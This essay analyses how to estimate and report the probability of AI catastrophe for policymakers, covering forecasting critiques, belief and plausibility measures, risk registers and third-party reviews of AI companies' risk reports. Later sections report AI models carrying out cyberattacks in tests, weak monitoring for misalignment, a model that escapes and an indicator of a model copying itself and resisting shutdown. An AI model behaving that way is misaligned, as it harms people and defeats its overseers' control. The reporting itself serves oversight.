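A forecaster could estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Counting a different set of drivers might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar events. None of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

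Even a large set of past cases may not give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a trend that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to estimate the probability of an attack that kills everyone. The result was 3 in a billion over 50 years, but it could be 1,000 times lower if the trend line bent very slightly downwards.

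A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they know enough about how frequency falls with size to estimate the chance of a catastrophic one. No comparable theory exists for AI, though some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is shaky, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

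The remaining option is to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with a superb record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' track records cannot be used to identify those who exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which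 penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would need about a hundred million.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and I roughly calculate that about 100,000 questions would be needed under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Nobody could assemble 1,000 questions like AI extinction, but weather forecasters and insurers could assemble that many about rare events in their own fields. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable in AI forecasts, but their claim is too broad to hold for every field.

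### Reasons the numbers might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. People who already worry about existential risk may also be more likely to take up forecasting. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, and if future tournaments do the same, participants can easily copy the published medians.

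Their point about scoring is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of the range he or she considers plausible. But a forecaster who finds 0.01% and 2% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the number an official needs to calculate expected losses.

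They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they believe the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for debating a law, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. They also say that if officials trust any estimates, they should trust the superforecasters', but the superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

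### Inaccurate numbers and unjustified coercion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue both that probability estimates of AI catastrophe are inaccurate and that governments would be wrong to coerce people because of them. These objections need separate answers.

Their second charge rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Many people and companies benefit from open models, so a government that bans their release owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

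Accuracy alone would not make a probability a legitimate basis for policy. If a forecaster with a flawless record put the risk at 30% and refused to give reasons, the estimate would probably be good, but a developer whose work the government banned because of it would still have no explanation. Publishing the reasoning makes even a rough estimate more legitimate, because people can dispute the reasoning, as critics did with Rasmussen's reactor study. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they think officials should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers.

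A government owes more justification for policies that demand more of people. The legitimacy objection is therefore strong against a ban on open models and weaker against a duty to report accidents, and it hardly applies to funding safety research.

The case against using these probabilities also rests on the assumption that leaving companies alone burdens nobody. But the people an AI system might kill have not agreed to the risk, and the belief that the risk is negligible is as controversial as the belief that it is 10%. Governments already make drug companies and reactor builders show that their products are safe before selling or running them. Whether AI companies should have to meet the same requirement is a political question that forecasts will not settle.

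### Does refusing a number leave one in the decision?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that everyone who takes a position on AI policy, including Narayanan and Kapoor, already has some model of what will happen. She worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she had a professional interest in defending forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports her. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that people interpret the same number in very different ways. They add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their limit at around 0.015%. Similarly, a government that rejects the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example because it considers the risk too small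 is acting as if the risk were below 1%.

But a refusal to act does not always reveal a probability. Jurors who acquit a defendant may think he is probably guilty but that the evidence is too weak to justify punishing him. An official can likewise reject a ban on open models because the evidence is too weak to justify one. Hickman's reply works against anyone who claims to weigh costs and benefits without numbers, but it doesn't answer the legitimacy objection.

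### Does uncertainty favour inaction?

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked how they could be so sure if the risk is impossible to estimate. We can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with seat belts. The claim that restrictions are unnecessary is harder to defend, because it does depend on the size of the risk.

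The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that ignorance should make people take the risk more seriously. Someone who does not know which way of estimating the risk is best should spread their belief over several, including some that produce high estimates. If an official gives 5% weight to a view on which the risk is 20%, their overall estimate must be at least 1%, even if every other view implies no risk. Chappell leans towards about 1% for existential catastrophe from all causes this century. He admits that his numbers are "basically made-up" but thinks they justify spending some, though nowhere near all, of society's resources on the problem.

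This kind of modesty can produce large errors. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks 1% would sound overconfident, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

Chappell's argument therefore needs positive reasons for the gloomy views, and he offers two: many AI experts are worried, and past hominids fared badly against more intelligent competitors. The real disagreement is whether those reasons justify giving the gloomy views 5% weight or 0.05%. At 0.05%, those views would contribute only 0.01% to the total.

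### Do forecasts help by naming warning signs?

Hickman thinks much of the value of forecasting comes from identifying events that would precede a catastrophe. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If that attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand.

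These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

Her real example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. In late January, when their forecast was 45%, President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility". The forecasts were useful, but a war that may start within weeks is much easier to forecast than extinction.

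Looking for warning signs is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as people can clearly judge whether the predicted event has happened. Hickman's argument is a good defence of forecasting in general, but a weak case for giving officials a single probability of extinction.

Another reader of the 2024 essay raised a problem that none of these replies solves. Nobody can define the risk from AI "without safety work", because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. By contrast, scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids while ignoring efforts to deflect them, and they can project warming without climate policy. Conditional forecasts avoid the problem if they compare two specific laws, rather than one law and a world without precautions.

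### The critics' position in November 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They call this the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it. A harmless median outcome is still compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

They recommended that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that attackers can use AI without the slow organizational changes that delay its effects on jobs. Their case against worrying too much about misuse therefore depends on how well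 defenders can keep up.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They plan to test for this regularly, to get early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote, but papers by newer models could be accepted.

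They sum up their outlook in four theses, none of which contains a probability or withdraws the 2024 objection. But they now pay more attention to evidence of danger and are looking for warning signs, much as Hickman suggested. If AI agents start to pass their tests, an official will still need someone to judge how much closer that brings a catastrophe.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that a single probability describes the danger poorly and proposes replacing it with different numbers.

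His main example is a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but you also don't know what is on the other three sides, and a probability mixes these two kinds of uncertainty.

| Measure | What it counts | Answer for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Sides you know have a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | Sides that could have a star | 4/6 |
| Probability | Stars among the sides you have seen | 1/3 |

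Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance is the difference between plausibility and belief. The probability of 1/3 assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 5/12, but belief and plausibility would stay the same.

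The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics in which belief in an outcome and belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%, as ordinary probabilities must. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, you have 80% belief in the accused's guilt and 0% belief in their innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

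In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He could mean very different things by that number. The answers in this table are invented, but both fit his number under Lohn's rule, which divides the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it.

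| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-understood gamble | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly unknown | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% |

An official would learn from the first set of answers that more research is unlikely to help, while the second set would give them a reason to find out what evidence is missing and who could collect it. The title of Irving's essay suggests that he would give answers closer to the second set.

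Lohn also shows that the two sides of the 2023 debate could in theory have had equal belief in catastrophe, even though their initial probabilities were 250 times apart. If both gave the evidence for catastrophe a weight of 0.05%, the sceptics could reach a probability of 0.1% by seeing strong evidence against it, and the concerned group could reach 25% by seeing almost none. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this happened, because the groups gave different reasons for expecting or dismissing a catastrophe.

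His conversion rule is a weak point because it leaves ignorance out of the calculation. Someone with 0.1% evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance would get a probability of 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes is just as natural and would give 49.9%. Officials should therefore ask experts both questions directly instead of letting an analyst infer the answers from a published p(doom).

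### What a wide interval tells an official

Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. If an official treats these as the lowest and highest probabilities the evidence allows, the expected result of the $10 billion safety measure ranges from a $9 billion loss to a $987 billion gain. The interval shows that the evidence does not settle the decision, but it gives the official no way to choose.

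An official who acts on belief will rarely regulate a new technology, because evidence of harm comes late, while one who acts on plausibility will regulate almost anything that nobody has studied. Lohn's method has no rule for choosing between belief and plausibility, so officials still have to decide who should bear the burden of proof.

High plausibility is also easy to misunderstand. As Lohn notes, "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" might lead to more aggressive policy, but many people who read in a headline that extinction is "99.7% plausible" would think it was nearly certain, when the expert meant that hardly any evidence rules it out.

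Combining experts' estimates raises further problems. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident, and shows how much the combined estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
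| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Same, but both experts read the same articles | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

In the first row, each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against, so their combined evidence is more convincing than either expert's alone. In the next two rows, the experts partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

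Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. An official who found it hard to choose between a mean and a median will not find it easier to choose among them. Lohn also concedes that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, because they have had less practice.

### Probability ranges and robust policies

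A plain range, such as "between 1% and 40%", gives an official much of the same information in a familiar form. Forecasters can also check whether outcomes fall within their ranges as often as they should, while no outcome could show that a belief of 5% was right. Lohn objects to fuller probability distributions because they force experts to assume a shape for their uncertainty that the experts can rarely justify.

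Lohn adds a separate question about evidence against the risk. This could catch the error Friedman found among officials, whose average probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to more than 100%. An expert whose evidence for and against a catastrophe came to more than 100% would notice the mistake immediately.

Robust decision-making doesn't require agreement on a probability. Analysts generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do acceptably in nearly all of them, as *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* explains. They also plan in advance how to adapt as events unfold. The following example applies a simplified version of the method, using invented costs for a halt to AI development and, as in the earlier example, a cost of $10 trillion for a catastrophe.

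| Policy | Net gain if the risk is 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety measure: costs $10 billion, cuts risk by a tenth | –$10 billion | 0 | +$90 billion | +$190 billion |
| Halt: costs $400 billion, cuts risk by half | –$400 billion | –$350 billion | +$100 billion | +$600 billion |

Officials can compare each policy with the best one in every column and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If they consider risks up to 10%, the safety measure wins easily, since it is never more than $10 billion worse than the best choice. If they include 20%, the safety measure falls short by $410 billion in that column, and the halt wins narrowly with a largest shortfall of $400 billion. Officials using this method must still make a judgment about probabilities, because they have to decide whether 20% is worth including.

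Several recent proposals for AI policy avoid relying on a single forecast. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) favours measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) favours policies that reduce uncertainty and work in a range of futures. RAND describes resilience as a hedge, since countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could come out ahead.

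Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence agreed, but asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. This is a fair test of any list of "low-regret" policies. A cheap reporting rule is easy to justify if the risk is 0.01%, but if the risk is 20%, a government that did nothing else would have made a terrible mistake.

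### Whether officials would decide better

Lohn reports no trial of belief and plausibility with officials. Planners have used robust decision-making for water supplies and flood defences, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it improves officials' decisions about AI catastrophe. There is a little more evidence for ranges, from an experiment with climate negotiators in Paris, though it concerned warming.

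The closest evidence on how officials respond to ignorance comes from the National War College, where officials preferred to wait when analysts said further work could change an estimate. If officials read a wide gap between belief and plausibility the same way, Lohn's questions would make them more likely to delay, whereas he thinks high plausibility could push them to act. An experiment could settle this by giving some officials an expert's judgement as "25%" and similar officials the same judgement as a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

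## How to elicit and report an estimate that officials can use

Governments and aid agencies have acted on estimates of uncertain dangers for years. Britain scores each danger, and aid agencies release money when a forecast passes an agreed probability.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment, ranks the country's most serious dangers. Officials score each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, assuming a reasonable worst case. The *National Risk Register* (2023) defines the scores as follows.

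| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The most severe risks in the 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register are a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). AI appears mainly as a factor that worsens other risks. The government added seven risks, including several cyber threats, and Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. One scored scenario is an attack that leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems. Recovery could take months (Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber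 Warnings*).

In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would cover loss of control over AI. He replied that the 2025 edition already treated AI as a "chronic risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chronic risks are slow, continuing pressures, and officials do not place them on the scoring grid.

The underlying assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out. The LEAP experts' lowest median forecast, 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow, comes to roughly 1 in 6,000 a year, well above that minimum. The two-year limit is the bigger obstacle to including AI catastrophe, because most published estimates run to 2050 or 2100.

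A score could also make the smaller risk look more serious. Suppose officials added an AI catastrophe with a 0.035% chance over two years of killing a tenth of the British population, about 7 million people. It would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. An accident with a 3% chance of killing 1,500 people would score 3 and 5, so it would rank higher, even though its expected toll is 45 deaths and the catastrophe's is 2,450. The top impact band starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, which is fine for planning hospital capacity but not for comparing an accident that kills 1,500 people with a catastrophe that kills 7 million.

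Mengesha and colleagues would rather plan without likelihoods. They write a varied set of scenarios and ask what the government would have to be able to do in each, such as shutting down the rented computers on which an escaped AI model is running. In their pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top of the capabilities they rated under most of the decision rules they tried. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, so they treat the ranking as tentative. The method can help a government prepare for a crisis, but an official can't use it to judge whether a law that might prevent one is worth its cost.

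### Forecast-based finance

Aid agencies use probabilities more directly. Under forecast-based finance, a donor decides in advance which forecast will trigger funding, how much to give and what the money will pay for.

The United Nations used this approach for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The first trigger was a forecast, up to 15 days ahead, of at least a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. The second was a five-day forecast that put the river well above its official danger level. The UN committed $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of roughly 23,000 households.

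Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agency did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, the first trigger should produce a false alarm at most half the time. Confirming that rate from experience would take decades because the flood comes only about once in five years, so forecasters have to test such triggers on past weather. The agencies can accept a high false-alarm rate because $53 still helps a poor family if the river stays low.

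A trigger for AI catastrophe would have to tolerate many more false alarms. At the 1% threshold for the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example, 99 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Few governments could keep public support if each one halted AI development. A low trigger suits measures that are useful even if no catastrophe is coming, such as outside testing of AI models.

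Officials who commit to a trigger before they see the forecast will also find it harder to move the threshold afterwards to suit their party.

### If-then commitments for AI

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take a particular step once an AI system shows a particular ability. The company doesn't have to predict when that will happen or how likely a catastrophe is.

One of these commitments took effect in August 2026. OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after its tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, which put the model past the company's "critical" threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The pause did not require anyone to agree on a p(doom) first. But OpenAI had chosen the threshold, run the tests and decided how much to pause, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide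 release.

A threshold is much less useful if people cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic thinks AI systems improving themselves may start to become a problem once AI has doubled the pace of progress. It reported in August that this had not happened, but that it was less confident of this than before (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

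An if-then rule can still depend on a probability, the probability that the "if" has already happened. Lawmakers could write that probability into the rule. For example, a company might have to act once an outside evaluator finds at least a 30% chance that its models have crossed the threshold, instead of waiting for proof.

Companies can also rewrite their own promises. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports (*Risk Report*, 2026). Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies' safety records, accused it of abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He has a point, since tests go out of date quickly, but a government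 cannot plan around a promise that the company can change whenever it likes. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to verify and enforce these commitments.

### What an outside review added to "low"

Anthropic describes some of its risk estimates in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own goals in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for this kind of danger, which it calls misalignment, from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the change was a response to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, and that three of the models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

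The "low" rating depends on other verbal claims, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%. Those two readers would disagree about the $10 billion safety measure.

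Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reason matters to officials because a low rating that depends on limited ability could become outdated with the next model, while one that depends on good safeguards might hold for years.

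They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a senator with only the public report could not have known.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so it had to take the company's account of its own tests largely on trust. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

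For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Officials therefore got a better-informed judgment, but had to take more of it on trust because they couldn't see the redacted evidence.

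An official would have learned more from METR's criticisms than from its verdicts. In May 2026, METR agreed with an earlier rating of "very low" for automated research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report (METR, 2026). It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Some people doubt that METR is independent enough to be a real check on AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also depends on the companies for access. Both give it a reason to go easy on them, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement.

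### Do ranges and disagreement reduce trust?

The experiments suggest that experts can report a range without losing much trust, provided the range is in numbers. They sometimes leave it out because they worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as an unemployment figure, as a single number, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Disclosing the uncertainty lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. In 2023, John Kerr and colleagues found similar results with 10,519 people in several countries who read COVID-19 statistics. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source, while a vague verbal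 warning could lower both.

Giving a probability may also protect trust when a forecast is wrong. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had students decide whether to salt roads before a cold night. Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more, and were less affected by forecast errors than those who saw only a predicted temperature.

Admitting that part of a risk can't be quantified may reduce trust more. In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. Giving a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but the increase disappeared when they added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Honest estimates of AI catastrophe need a similar warning, so forecasters should expect to lose some trust by including it.

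Showing that experts disagree is riskier than showing a range. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people preferred sources who agreed on something vague to sources who were precise but contradicted each other. Officials at the National War College were more inclined to wait when analysts disagreed on a question that further work was unlikely to settle. But the Paris policymakers found a chart of every climate model as credible as a simple box, so people may accept a spread of answers more easily in a single chart than from two experts who argue.

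Most of this research tested members of the public, using measurable quantities. Nobody knows whether the results hold for ministers reading about extinction. Hiding a wide spread in expert estimates would still be risky, because a journalist or an opponent can easily find an expert who disagrees.

### What a conditional forecast can say about a law

Conditional forecasts can be badly misleading about how much a law would reduce the risk.

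Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI incident next year. Congress has an 80% chance of passing a safety law if the incident happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% after an incident and 1% otherwise, and the law would halve the risk in both cases.

| | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 16% | 5% |
| No incident, law passes | 16% | 0.5% |
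| Incident, no law | 4% | 10% |
| No incident, no law | 64% | 1% |

A forecaster who gets all of this right will put the risk at 2.75% if the law passes and about 1.5% if it does not. The first figure is nearly double the second, even though the law halves the risk, because Congress is more likely to pass the law when the world is already more dangerous.

To avoid this problem, forecasters can estimate the risk assuming the law takes effect on a given date for reasons unrelated to any incident, such as a change in Senate leadership. They can also give separate estimates for scenarios with and without an incident. Anyone who reports a conditional forecast should say which question the forecasters answered.

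### A specimen estimate

The one-page estimate below is for an official considering the $10 billion safety measure. Every number in the middle column is invented. The right-hand column gives the reason for including each line and marks those based only on judgment.

| Line | Invented entry | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and date | AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive, within a five-year period ending by 31 December 2036 | A change of wording doubled AI researchers' median from 5% to 10% |
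| Policy assumed | The laws in force on 1 December 2026 stay the same | Some policymakers in Paris may have answered for the emissions they expected, not the ones they were told to assume |
| Median | 2% (mean 5.4%) | The same survey answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% |
| All 20 answers, in % | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20, 30 | Kerr and colleagues found that a numerical range cost little trust |
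| Answers above the 1% threshold | 12 of 20 | Judgment alone |
| Basis and confidence | Evidence: weak, with no past cases. Disagreement: wide. Chance that a year of outside testing moves the median below 1% or above 4%: 20% | War College officials responded to disagreement and to the prospect of learning more |
| Interests | Three contributors work for AI companies. Without them the median is 1.5% | Drug companies' sponsorship was linked to favourable findings. That disclosure helps officials is judgment alone |
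| Records | 14 contributors have scores on at least 50 AI questions. None has a record on catastrophes | Tournament scores did not track beliefs about existential risk |
| Main cause of disagreement | Whether AI research will be automated by 2030. The six highest contributors give this 60%, the six lowest 10% | One case: Obama's question about why his advisers differed |
| Effect of outside testing | Median falls to 1.5%, mean to 4.2% | City staff responded more to effect size than to anything else, though not for AI |
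| Effect of a 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Median falls to 1.8%, mean to 4.9% | Same |
| Indicator 1, by the end of 2027 | An evaluator sees a model copy itself and resist shutdown without being told to (5% chance). The estimate becomes 6% if so, 1.8% if not | Judgment alone |
| Indicator 2, by the end of 2027 | An evaluator confirms that AI has doubled the pace of AI research at a leading company (30% chance). The estimate becomes 3.4% if so, 1.4% if not | Judgment alone |
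| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or when Congress passes an AI safety law | Assumptions behind long COVID-19 projections held for about 22 weeks |

An organizer could get these answers with the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI's modellers used for cyberattacks. Half of the contributors would estimate the chance that no catastrophe happens, to catch any bias towards saying yes. For the policy questions, contributors would assume that each law takes effect for reasons unrelated to any incident.

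An official can use this page to value and compare policies, which a bare "2%" does not allow. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, outside testing is worth $50 billion using the medians and $120 billion using the means. The 90-day wait is worth $20 billion and $50 billion, respectively. Testing is worth more either way, so an official choosing between two laws of equal cost would not have to decide whether to use the medians or the means.

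The official can also check that the indicators are consistent with the current estimate of 2%. A 5% chance of the estimate rising to 6% and a 95% chance of it falling to 1.8% average out at about 2%, so they are consistent. If the average were 4%, the panel would be contradicting itself, much like the sceptic in Hickman's example.

An indicator needs a definition that leaves little room for argument. The LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after their survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. If the definition had not specified first release, people who expected a restriction and people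 who did not could both have claimed to be right.

The indicator lines are still the weakest part of the specimen. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts, participants expected even one of the best indicators to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. It's also unclear how many officials would read all 14 lines. The American city employees who compared programmes with 15 features seem to have paid little attention to most of those features, so the event, the assumed policy and the two policy effects should probably come first.

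### How people could misuse the page

People will quote an estimate without its conditions. The LEAP experts' median estimates for the same kind of AI catastrophe range from 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow to 10% by 2100 if it is rapid. A lobbyist quoting the first figure and a campaigner quoting the second would both be citing the same survey accurately, but they would seem to disagree by a factor of 125.

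A panel can make its estimate harder to misquote by writing the sentence it wants people to quote. For example, it could write: "If the law stays as it is, 11 of 20 panellists see at least a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2036." A newspaper may still shorten this to "experts see 2% chance of AI apocalypse", but an official who gets a call about the headline can point to the panel's own sentence.

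Organizers can also choose which numbers to report in order to persuade. From the 20 invented answers, an organizer who wants regulation could report a mean of 5.4% or a risk "as high as 30%", and one who opposes it could just as accurately report that six of the experts put the risk below 1%. The best protection is for organizers to publish the question, the list of contributors and the averaging rule before anyone answers, and all the answers afterwards.

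Contributors can also slant their own answers. Someone who wants attention might exaggerate, which would distort the mean much more than the median. Companies have reasons to understate their ratings. By late October 2026, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and a rating of "high" at that time could have cost it a lot of money.

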